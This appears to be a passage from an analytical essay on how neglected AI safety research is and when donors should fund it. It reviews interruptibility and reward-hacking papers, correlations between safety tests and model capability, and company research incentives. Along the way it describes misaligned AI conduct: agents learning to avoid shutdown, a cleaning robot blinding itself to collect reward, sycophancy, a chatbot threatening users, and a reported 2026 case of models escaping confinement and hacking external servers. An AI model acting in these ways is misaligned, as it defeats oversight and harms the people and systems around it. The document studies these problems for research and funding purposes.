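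The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was much closer to technical safety research. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, opened it in August 2016 with $5.6m from Open Philanthropy. Farquhar counted only $50,000 of spending by the centre in 2016 and $500,000 in 2017, because a new centre has to hire people before it can spend its money. Counting the full $5.6m in 2016 would have almost doubled that year's total for the whole field. He warned that slow hiring at the new centres could hold back the field's spending.

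### What the researchers produced

Two papers from the summer of 2016 give a better idea of what the first industry researchers were doing. In one, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong looked for a way to interrupt an AI system during learning without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, which gives the robot more reason to stay indoors, although its owner still wants the boxes outside brought in. In a worse case, a robot might learn to disable its off switch.

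In Orseau and Armstrong's solution, an interruption temporarily overrides the robot's choice of action, so that the robot appears to have decided to stop, and the task stays the same. The robot also needs a learning method that the override doesn't distort. Q-learning, a standard method, judges an action by the best thing the robot could do next, so under the right conditions the robot still learns the true value of going outside. Sarsa, another standard method, uses what the robot actually does next, so interruptions distort its estimates. They showed that a simple change to Sarsa fixes this.

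These results are mathematical proofs about what happens in the long run. For Q-learning, they hold only if the robot keeps trying every action in every situation and the operator's stop signal sometimes fails, though less and less often. Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether all learning methods could be repaired so easily.

The problem is closely related to the shutdown problem, which MIRI had chosen in 2014 because it didn't expect normal AI research to solve it. Laurent Orseau worked at DeepMind, so an industry researcher had taken up a similar problem within two years, which counts against MIRI's forecast. However, Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was also affiliated with MIRI. He held a fellowship named after Alexander Tamas (Pickles, *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*), and the paper thanks Tamas. The result is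 therefore hard to credit to industry alone.

The other paper had more influence on the field. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five problems that researchers could start testing on existing systems. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and illustrated each problem with an office cleaning robot:

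- Avoiding side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- Avoiding reward hacking: the robot gets its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, although it can't ask people about every object it finds.
- Safe exploration: the robot experiments with new ways of mopping, but it must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
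- Robustness to distributional shift: the robot learned its job in a factory, and the harsh cleaning materials that worked there would damage an office.

There was already considerable research on the last two. Side effects and reward hacking had received much less attention. The authors suggested this was because simple systems in simple settings rarely cause these problems, and they expected both to matter more as AI systems became more complex and autonomous.

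Side effects are surprisingly hard to prevent. A robot penalised for any difference between the room now and the room when it started would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. It is better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but that also fails in some cases, since a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it. Amodei and colleagues offered several ideas of this kind and described them as preliminary.

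The paper is an agenda and a review of earlier work, and the experiments in it are proposals for other people to run. It shows that researchers at two leading laboratories thought the problems real and worth their colleagues' time, which MIRI's staff had doubted would happen without a push. It tells us less about what Google or OpenAI would have paid for unprompted. Amodei and Steinhardt were both advisers to Open Philanthropy, Amodei had sat on the Future of Life Institute's review panel, and Christiano had won one of its grants. (Whether donors' money helped to create the industry teams is a question for a later section.)

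Industry produced more in 2017. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which described an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, a model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the system trains on the model's predictions. It partly addresses the oversight problem, because people have to judge only a small share of what the system does. DeepMind also released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple test environments. According to Timelines Wiki, DeepMind found that existing algorithms did badly on them, as one would expect of algorithms not designed for safety.

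### Was industry already doing it?

In 2014, companies were not doing safety research aimed at extreme risks. Google had its ethics board, but neither Karnofsky's list nor Farquhar's count includes any company with a safety research programme that year. Companies were working to make their products reliable, but how much that helped is a separate question.

By the end of 2016, about five people in industry were working on safety, roughly one for each problem in Amodei and colleagues' paper, and some had only just started their jobs. Industry accounted for 34% of technical safety spending on Farquhar's figures, or 25% without OpenAI. Karnofsky had said in May 2016 that his grants wouldn't be redundant, and for that year he was clearly right. A donor could have paid for a second full-time researcher on almost any of the five problems without duplicating much of what companies were doing.

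The claim had become more reasonable by 2017. The two best-known AI laboratories had safety teams that were publishing practical methods, and Farquhar's forecast of $2.1m implied about seven researchers in industry, up from none three years before. But he expected universities and non-profits to account for 63% of technical spending that year. Seven people are also too few to support much of a forecast, since a company could quickly double or close a team that small.

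## Does research done for other reasons make safety less neglected?

Farquhar counted researchers by their aims, so he left out anyone whose work helped with safety unintentionally. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a similar definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this fits awkwardly with how people in the field talk. This definition is also unhelpful to donors, because research can help with a problem whatever its motive. An engineer who stops a driverless car from misreading signs in fog may never have heard of extreme risks from AI, but her method could still help against them. Work like hers, done for other reasons but also helpful to AI safety, is adjacent research.

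### An estimate for universities

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech (2020) tried to estimate how much adjacent research universities were doing. Small counts of the people working on AI safety had helped convince him that it was the best thing to work on, but he had come to think those counts were too low. He argued that academics in nearby areas contribute at least on the same order as dedicated safety groups such as MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI.

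Leech's argument relies on two overlaps. First, some research that makes AI more capable also makes today's systems safer. Robustness is the usual example, since a system that breaks whenever its input is noisy is both unsafe and not very useful. Second, some research on the safety of today's systems will help people control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The second overlap is more controversial, but his argument requires only that some of the work transfers. A good candidate is interpretability, research on what happens inside a trained AI model and why it produces its outputs. Academics were already publishing a great deal on it, and it was a core part of 6 of the 11 proposals for making AGI safe in a recent summary.

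He combined the overlaps in a formula:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- SR is the share of academic AI research that is relevant to long-term safety, meaning the control of AGI.
- C is the share that is capabilities research.
- S is the share that is short-term safety research, on today's systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety.

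Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academics work on AI. He multiplied that by SR and cut the result by 80%, because he assumed that a unit of adjacent work contributes 80% less to solving the problem than a unit of work aimed at it. He wanted a lower bound, so he left out industry and every other academic discipline. He also left out some advantages of universities, such as having senior researchers who can train junior ones.

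He supplied his own guesses for the shares but warned readers not to trust the averages that came out. The shares below are assumptions for illustration. Suppose there are 90,000 academics, C is 80%, S is 5%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. Then

SR = (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.004 + 0.005 = 0.009.

That makes 810 relevant researchers, equivalent to 162 dedicated ones after the discount. Leech cited a review of the dedicated field's work in 2019 that covered about 110 researchers. Together, the two groups would be equivalent to 272 dedicated researchers. With logarithmic returns, one more dedicated researcher would then be worth about 40% as much as if only the 110 were counted (110 ÷ 272).

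SL appears in both halves of the formula, so the answer rises and falls in proportion to it:

| SL | Relevant academics | Equivalent after an 80% discount | Equivalent after a 98% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 16 | 2 |
| 10% | 810 | 162 | 16 |
| 30% | 2,430 | 486 | 49 |

The number of academics matters much less. Using the low or high end of Leech's range only changes the 162 to 151 or 185. SL is also the hardest share to measure, because nobody can yet check which of today's methods will work on AGI. Leech accepted that this work would have almost no relevance if short-term and long-term safety turned out to be quite different kinds of problem.

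### Does it matter what researchers are aiming at?

The 98% in the table comes from Vojta Kovařík, who asked in a reply how much usefulness research loses when the researcher doesn't know that extreme risk from AI could be a problem. He thought the loss might be only 10%, but he wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%.

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave Leech roughly a 30% chance of being about right. He thought it more likely that the discount should be larger, because AI alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend) "probably requires really focused attention", and people trying to do something else would probably not help much with some of the core problems. He guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. In the example above, the 810 academics would then produce as much as 47 dedicated researchers, a discount of 94%.

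Shlegeris also used Leech's own examples to argue against him. Leech had listed nine useful ideas from academia, such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave. The nine had taken two decades, and Leech himself thought that two pieces of work by the dedicated safety field in 2019 were more significant than any of them. Leech answered that he had just happened across the nine. He asked whether anyone had reviewed the contributions systematically, since comparing them by value would be clearly better than his headcount.

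Another reply came from a commenter named Dan, who was introducing AI models to hospital radiology clinics. By early 2020 he had listed some 30 methods for explaining the decisions of AI systems, and the number of papers on the subject was growing. He believed that more than 90% of this work had very little value for understanding how the models function, since most of it aimed to increase people's trust in them. If he was right, a donor who judged from the number of papers that interpretability was crowded would have overestimated the amount of useful work roughly tenfold. This is one practitioner's estimate, but it gives a reason to think that the overlap between safety research and research done for other reasons can be small even when both are called interpretability.

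Other readers accepted that adjacent research exists but doubted that it made safety less neglected in any way that mattered. One pointed out that the same argument would apply to almost any field. It would be weird to call animal welfare crowded because universities employ many people to study animals, even though some of that research bears on which animals are sentient. The size of a neighbouring field therefore doesn't show by itself that a cause is less neglected. But the overlap may be larger for AI safety than for animal welfare, because an engineer who works on robustness is at least trying to stop an AI system from failing.

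Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours added that adjacent research should change a donor's ranking of causes only if AI safety gets more help from it than other causes do. In the example, adjacent research is about one and a half times as large as the dedicated field. If that were true of every cause, the value of an extra researcher would fall by the same factor everywhere and the ranking would not change. Todd expected counting adjacent research to matter most for causes that look very small. He thought it probably did make AI safety look less neglected compared with climate change, but maybe not compared with other tiny fields.

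Leech asked whether his estimate changed the priority of AI safety and answered "Probably not". He considered the field still extremely small relative to investment in capabilities, and highly neglected relative to its importance. After reading the replies, he decided that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". He still thought the absolute amount of adjacent research mattered to people planning their work, who need to know whether thousands of other researchers are on their way.

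### Do more capable models become safer?

Leech had to guess how much capabilities research helps with safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured something close to this by checking whether more capable AI models also did better on safety tests.

They calculated a single capabilities score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 standard tests of general abilities, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. The statistical method they used finds the one dimension along which the models differ most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They scored every safety test so that a higher number meant a safer model, then compared the models' ranking on each safety test with their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, −100% means one is the reverse of the other, and zero means they are unrelated.

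As a yardstick, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Some of their results were:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
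| MT-Bench | Gives helpful replies in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Avoids seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

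Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests they studied closely tracked general capability. A company could therefore raise its scores on these tests by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

In the ethics results, more capable models were much better at recognising what is right, but they were also more sycophantic and did worse in the games that test for power-seeking. Ren and colleagues cautiously suggest that tests of moral knowledge may measure capability, while tests of how a model tends to behave measure something else.

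A test can also track capability because of how somebody designed it. Calibration, for instance, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose one model is right half the time and always says it is 50% sure, while another is right 95% of the time and always says it is 99% sure. (Lower scores are better.)

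First model: (0.50 − 0.50)² + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

Second model: (0.95 − 0.99)² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.049

The second model scores much better, although only the first is perfectly calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

Ren and colleagues conclude that if a test accurately measures a safety property and its scores rise with capability, later models will probably improve on that property anyway. Safety researchers should therefore move to problems that persist or get worse as models grow. A donor should count little or none of the capabilities industry's general work as effort on those problems. A company may still fix one because its customers complain, but it will have to work on it deliberately.

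One reason to be careful with this conclusion is that a high correlation may partly result from earlier safety research. Developers had trained all 26 chat models to follow instructions, and safety researchers had helped invent RLHF, one of the main methods for doing so. When Ren and colleagues tested models without that training, the correlation was lower but still substantial, at 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench, so earlier safety work probably explains only part of the pattern.

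Some of the tests also don't measure success at the safety problem. Ren and colleagues criticise research on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check) because scores on two of its standard question sets correlate closely with capability. But researchers use hard questions in these experiments to find out whether a person can get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. A model doesn't become easier to supervise just because it answers more of the questions correctly. The correlation shows that raw scores on these questions are a bad measure of progress on oversight, but it doesn't show whether ordinary progress in capability will solve the problem.

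### Evidence from newer models

The models in that study are far behind today's, but later work mostly supports the claim that safe behaviour doesn't simply come with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how readily AI agents resort to dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of only about 10% between safety on this test and general capability. It measured capability by LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Ren and colleagues had examined the same ranking a year earlier as a test of alignment and warned that it mostly tracked capability.

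*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) suggests that the relationship between capability and safety isn't stable. The correlation between capability and a misalignment measure was −45% across 21 models but +7% across 19 models added later. Models from different developers also differed in safety despite similar scores on knowledge tests, as one would expect if safety depends on developers' choices. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, also finds capability and safety only partly correlated. It reports that training agents to behave safely made them much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict.

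However, the correlations may be low because many safety tests are poor. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 tests and found that capability tests with the same label generally ranked models in similar orders, but safety tests with the same label often didn't. For refusal and bias, the correlations between tests were frequently near or below zero. If two tests of the same property disagree, a low correlation between either test and capability is weak evidence of how the property relates to capability.

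The problem doesn't affect every test. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, two measures of whether models comply with harmful requests were still 72% correlated after an adjustment for general knowledge, so both seem to detect a real trait distinct from what a model knows. There is therefore a fairly good case that ordinary progress won't solve harmful compliance, and a weaker one for bias, where the tests conflict.

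None of these studies measures SL, the share that mattered most in Leech's formula. They compare current models on current tests, and can't show whether a method that makes those models safer will still work on much more powerful ones.

### When to count adjacent research

A donor should count adjacent research to the extent that it would make progress on the particular problem the grant is for. Write R for the resources that go directly to that problem, A for the adjacent resources, and w for how much a unit of adjacent work achieves on the problem compared with a unit of direct work. With logarithmic returns, the progress from one more unit of direct work is

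k / (R + wA).

The weight w runs from 0, where adjacent research doesn't count, to 1, where it counts in full. Leech's 80% discount sets w at 0.2 for the academics who pass his filter, and Shlegeris's guess puts it at about 0.06.

The best guide to w, how much other research should count against a grant, is whether achieving the other researchers' goals would also solve the donor's problem. When a company makes its model more accurate, the model repeats fewer common misconceptions, so nearly all research on accuracy should count against a grant for reducing them. The same research should hardly count against a grant to reduce sycophancy, because sycophancy got worse as models became more capable.

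Donors should make this count separately for each problem, because work on one part of safety may not substitute for work on another. A reader of Leech's post gave the example of robustness and alignment, both of which we probably need. Ten thousand more robustness researchers would leave alignment as neglected as before, and might make alignment work more valuable, since solving one problem is of limited use without solving the other.

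A problem can also stay unsolved without being neglected. Dan H, a commenter on the EA Forum, pointed out that hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend AI systems against inputs designed to fool them. On a standard set of images, the best defences still failed more than half the time against changes that people could barely see. All of those researchers should be counted because they were working on exactly this problem. Their lack of success is a reason to lower k, the measure of tractability.

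Adjacent research is easy to count twice. 80,000 Hours usually leaves it out of a field's size and lowers tractability instead, reasoning that extra direct work makes less difference when most progress comes from elsewhere. That gives the same answer as the formula above. In the earlier example, a donor can either divide by 272, or divide by 110 and multiply tractability by 0.4. Making both adjustments would undervalue the grant by a factor of about 2.5, and making neither would overvalue it by the same factor.

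## Which kinds of safety research do companies have their own reasons to fund?

Companies do much of the adjacent research, and they also pay for research aimed at safety when they expect to profit from it. A chatbot that insults customers loses sales, and a serious accident can bring lawsuits and stricter laws. A company that cares only about profit will shift money between safety and capabilities research until an extra dollar earns the same in either.

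Write f(s) for what the company earns by spending s on safety research, and g(c) for what it earns by spending c on capabilities research. The company stops where

f′(s) = g′(c),

meaning that one more dollar would earn the same on either side.

The condition doesn't count effects on people outside the company. Many of the benefits of safety research are externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the one who acts. If a new method prevents an accident that would have hurt a million strangers, the company gains only what it would have lost itself.

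For example, suppose an extra dollar of capabilities research earns a company $1.50. Suppose also that safety research has logarithmic returns, so that an extra dollar earns the company 30/s dollars when it is spending s million dollars a year. The company then stops where 30/s = 1.5, which is $20 million a year. If each dollar of safety research also brings outsiders nine times what it brings the company, the total gain from an extra dollar is 300/s dollars. Assuming that capabilities research neither helps nor harms outsiders, the best level of spending for everyone together is where 300/s = 1.5, which is $200 million a year. The company spends a tenth of that, even though its last dollar of safety research brings outsiders $13.50.

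Safety spending also depends on how profitable capabilities research is. If a dollar of capabilities research started to earn $3, the company would cut its safety budget to $10m, even though its models were no safer than before.

### When a donor pays for the same work

Displacement follows from the marginal condition. Suppose a foundation pays for $5m of the company's safety research. If the company kept its own safety budget at $20m, total safety spending would be $25m and the last dollar would earn the company only $1.20. The company therefore moves $5m of its own money to capabilities, and total safety spending returns to $20m.

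A September 2026 argument applies this reasoning to the whole field. Its conclusion is that safety research with commercial value to AI companies has roughly zero counterfactual impact, because the companies would have paid for it anyway. This holds for employees as well as donors. An engineer who trains a company's models not to take harmful actions is doing a job that the company would have filled without her. Her effect could even be slightly negative if an equally good hire would have cost more, because the company can spend the savings on building more capable AI faster. Outsiders who publish their work save money for every company that uses it, though on this argument the harm is minor because safety budgets are small.

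It also makes two exceptions. People who care about safety may do the work better than people who only want a good test score, and they may refuse to cover up a fault in a way that leaves the model deceptive. Some companies may spend more on extreme risks than their commercial interests require.

The argument is much weaker for research that companies can't profit from. Suppose that research on how different companies' AI systems behave towards each other earns our company only a hundredth as much, or 0.3/s. The company would then spend $200,000 a year on it. A $5m grant can't displace more than that $200,000, so at least $4.8m pays for new work.

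"Roughly zero" is a strong claim, and it partly depends on how capabilities research pays off. In the example, the company could put another $5m into capabilities without lowering the return. If returns there are logarithmic too, and the company divides a fixed budget B between the two, then after a grant of G the total spent on safety is

[a / (a + b)] × (B + G),

where a and b measure how much the company earns from safety and from capabilities. The fraction a/(a + b) is also the share of its own budget that the company would give to safety without the grant. A company that gives safety 4% therefore turns a $5m grant into $200,000 of extra safety research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) put safety teams at less than 5% of staff at every large AI company it listed, and at less than 1% in one case. Staff numbers are only a rough guide to budgets, but they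 suggest that very little of a grant survives *if* the company can use the donor's research in place of its own.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that outside research would substitute for the company's own. An outside group will often ask different questions from the company's team, or check the company's claims, and in those cases the company has less reason to cut back its own research. A later section covers whether companies cut back in practice.

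The commercial value of safety can also change quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped confinement during internal testing and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and executed. By the end of the month, lawmakers were citing the incident to support new rules. One proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of advanced AI to undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026).

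If such pressure doubled what safety research earns our company, from 30/s to 60/s, it would raise its safety budget from $20m to $40m with no help from donors. The equilibrium argument describes the incident as a shift of this kind. It concedes that commercial incentives to work on extreme risks used to be quite low, so donors who ignored them in the past probably didn't waste much. Its advice now is to be wary of funding anything that looks as if an AI company could produce it within a couple of months. (It also makes a separate claim about warning signs, which belongs with the question of whether others will act in time.)

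New rules don't always lead companies to do more safety research. UVA Darden reports a warning that companies might hide vulnerabilities if they expected automatic punishment for reporting them. A company that expects this also has a reason not to look for faults.

### One customer, one system

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, tried to work out which problems companies would solve for their own reasons. He scored ten research areas, each out of ten, on how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. He also scored how much new work in each area would help to prevent human extinction or something equally bad. He described all the scores as entirely subjective.

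| Area | What its researchers try to do | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Teach AI systems what people want | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several AI systems that interact | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Robustness | Keep systems working when conditions change | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
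| Fairness | Make a system's decisions fair | 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Human-robot interaction | Improve how people and machines work together | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Prevent unintended damage | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Computational social choice | Use algorithms to make group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Accountability | Make it easier to hold people responsible for what AI does | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
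| Agent foundations | Work out the basic theory of agents and decisions | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Critch used "neglect" to mean how little technical progress an area had made relative to what he thought it needed, so a well-funded area could still score high if its researchers were stuck. Donors usually measure neglectedness differently, although his forecasts depend largely on where he expected companies to put their effort.

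Critch thought robustness would never be neglected, because no company can sell a product that fails whenever conditions change. Preference learning was already crucial to advertising. He considered interpretability fairly neglected in 2020, but expected companies to find that they couldn't improve their products without understanding them better. Agent foundations was at the opposite extreme from robustness. He guessed that about half of the world's progress in it came from MIRI, and he didn't expect universities to take it up.

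He had explained these forecasts two months earlier in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He argued that most of the economy consists of selling to individual customers and companies. An AI system that does what its customer wants is worth a lot of money, so companies will work hard on making one system serve one user. He expected a second wave of commercial incentives to reach transparency, fairness and accountability within about ten years. At the time he saw no company advertising for "transparency engineers", which he took as a sign that transparency wasn't yet profitable.

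Critch thought that work that is "both hard and not profitable" would stay neglected. His main example was getting many AI systems, owned by many different parties, to cooperate. He compared this to pollution. A commuter drives to work because the trip benefits her, and the harm from her exhaust is spread across everyone else. Similarly, each AI system could do exactly what its owner wants while the systems together make the world unlivable.

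A company whose own model causes an accident will face public anger and will try to fix the model. When harm comes from the way several companies' systems interact, nobody in particular is responsible for preventing it, and each company can blame the others. Critch compared this to a patient who gets a large medical bill because nobody checked the insurance. The insurer, the doctor, the office staff and the patient could each have prevented it, and none of them wanted it to happen. A government can set rules for the self-driving cars on its own roads, but no government can set rules for the whole world.

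Critch's scores also show how much a donor's choice can depend on whether she considers present or future neglect. He didn't combine the scores himself, but if we multiply helpfulness by neglect in 2020, interpretability comes second of the ten areas with 48, behind accountability with 56. With his forecast for 2030, interpretability drops to 16 and ties for fifth, while accountability stays first with 40. Agent foundations is the most neglected area at every date but never comes first, because Critch gave it only 3 for helpfulness. Multiplying rough scores is crude, but interpretability falls so far that small changes to the scores wouldn't reverse the drop.

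### Would companies solve even the easy case?

Critch went further, arguing that work on robustness and preference learning does little to prevent catastrophe even when it succeeds. He assumed that companies release a product once it reaches a certain level of reliability, so better methods lead to an earlier release but not a more reliable product. On this view, a grant for robustness research may do harm rather than just duplicate a company's work, because it gives society less time to prepare.

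Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF, disagreed in the comments and found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities against one another. Suppose a company releases a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 150. With the old methods, it might release one that scores 90 for reliability and 60 for speed. If new methods make reliability easier to achieve, it might choose 100 and 50 instead, and the public would get a safer product. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither gave data on how companies decide.

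Christiano also thought that solving the case of one user and one system would do more good than Critch did. He still found it plausible that AI systems would end up trying to do things that nobody wants, and giving developers better control reduces that risk directly. If developers had that control, people could use familiar institutions for the rest. Firms and governments could run AI systems on behalf of their members, and systems that represent individuals could deal with each other in markets and democracies. Christiano agreed that many serious problems would remain, but thought the best responses were to improve the institutions and to make AI better at tasks that help guide society. He didn't think computer scientists were the best people for that work.

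Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier, and may hasten a bad outcome. He wanted AI systems that fit into society from the start because other people can see what they are doing and that they are fair. He thought failures of this kind were more likely to cause human extinction than any single system disobeying its users.

Other readers asked whether the market would deliver even the part that Critch took for granted. A commenter, Nisan, said he would believe it if any product that could pass a company's internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits were also safe enough not to end the world, but he didn't think alignment was that easy. The marginal condition supports his doubt, because a company has less incentive to make its model obey customers once they are satisfied, and that may happen well before the model is safe enough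 to trust with a power grid.

Rohin Shah, who was optimistic about default outcomes, thought he and Critch might agree about how strong companies' incentives were. If so, they disagreed about governance, where Shah was much more optimistic. A donor who agrees with Shah has less reason to fund either kind of work, while one who agrees with Nisan should fund both.

### Eighty papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and wanted to help funders avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway.

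They looked for papers on how to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accident or misuse. A paper qualified if it appeared on one of the companies' websites or its first author worked at one of the companies. They read through the websites, searched a preprint server for titles with certain keywords, and found 80 papers. They drew up 11 categories from existing research agendas and experts' advice, then put each paper in the one that fitted best.

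| Area | Papers | Share | Their forecast of company effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Stays high |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Stays high |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Stays high |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Stays high |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Rises somewhat |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Rises somewhat |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Stays low |
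| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | Rises somewhat |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Stays low |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Stays low |
| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do) | 0 | 0% | Rises somewhat |

Mechanistic interpretability translates the numbers inside a model into concepts people can understand. Together with human feedback, it accounts for 50 of the 80 papers.

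Companies don't publish everything, so the team also asked what a company would gain from each kind of research. They considered three incentives, which were reputation, regulation and usefulness. A good reputation helps a company attract customers and staff. Microsoft's reputation suffered when Sydney, an alter ego of its Bing chatbot, threatened users. Some research also helps a company comply with the law, and some makes its product better.

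Research on human feedback does well on all three. RLHF makes a chatbot much more helpful and less likely to offend people or give advice on committing crimes. But the category also includes debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Debate was years from practical use, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that would be useful sooner. A donor who saw the 39% and ruled out the whole category could therefore miss debate, which companies had little reason to fund.

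The case for interpretability was more mixed. Few customers notice it, but good work helps a company hire researchers. It could help a company comply with laws that require AI systems to explain their decisions, but progress might also encourage governments to pass such laws. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, out of a total that the study gives as 17 in its text and 19 in its table. Delaney and colleagues suggested that this large share might reflect Anthropic's values and history more than any general commercial incentive. If so, the share could shrink if Anthropic's management changed.

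### What they expected companies to leave alone

The team named three areas that had few or no papers and that companies would probably continue to avoid.

Model organisms of misalignment are AI models that researchers deliberately build to show a bad trait, such as deception, so they can study it. A company has several reasons to avoid this research. News that it has built a deceptive model may alarm the public, and the findings may lead to stricter regulation. If an accident happens later, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent because it knew about the danger. The models are also simpler than the company's best ones, so studying them does little to improve its products. Yet Anthropic's researchers had pioneered the method, and the team thought the company might continue the work against its apparent interests. A reader called sanyer pointed out that the effect on regulation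 depends on the results. If researchers tried hard to produce a deceptive model and failed, that would be evidence that alignment is easier than people fear, and companies might welcome it.

Multi-agent safety deals with dangers that arise when AI systems interact, the kind of problem Critch had expected companies to neglect. Delaney and colleagues gave much the same reason for neglect, that blame is hard to assign when several companies' systems cause harm together. They added that companies might have to cooperate on the research, which could run into antitrust law. But they also saw an incentive for companies that sell AI agents to do this research, because those agents need to work well with others. The zero in the table understates the work companies were doing, because the search missed papers from DeepMind's game theory team and on Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation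 between AI systems.

Safety by design is research into ways of building AI that are safer from the start than today's methods, for example by proving mathematically that a system stays below a certain level of risk. Companies could not expect a quick return from it. However, a British government agency had already committed £59m to one version of the idea, so a donor couldn't conclude from the companies' two papers that the area was short of money.

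Unlearning also gets more attention than company publications suggest. The three companies had produced only two relevant papers on it, but more than a thousand teams entered a Google DeepMind competition for new unlearning methods.

The forecast for control is harder to defend. The team found no papers on it, little publicity value, no relevant regulation and no benefit to products, except that a company might be able to deploy models it couldn't otherwise trust. They still expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it worked, because they saw no particular reason for companies to avoid it. Sanyer asked why control wasn't on the list of areas that needed outside help, which was a fair question given the incentives the study described. The forecast also gives donors something to fund, since someone outside the companies has to pay for the demonstration.

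The team recommended outside funding for safety evaluations, which test whether a model is dangerous, regardless of how much companies spend on them. A company has good reasons to develop these tests, but it also has a reason to make them easy to pass. Outside firms that a company pays may have the same problem, as financial auditors sometimes do. This is an important limit on the equilibrium argument, because a strict test from an independent group can catch dangers that a company's lenient test might miss, even if a count of papers puts both in the same category.

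### How far to trust the count

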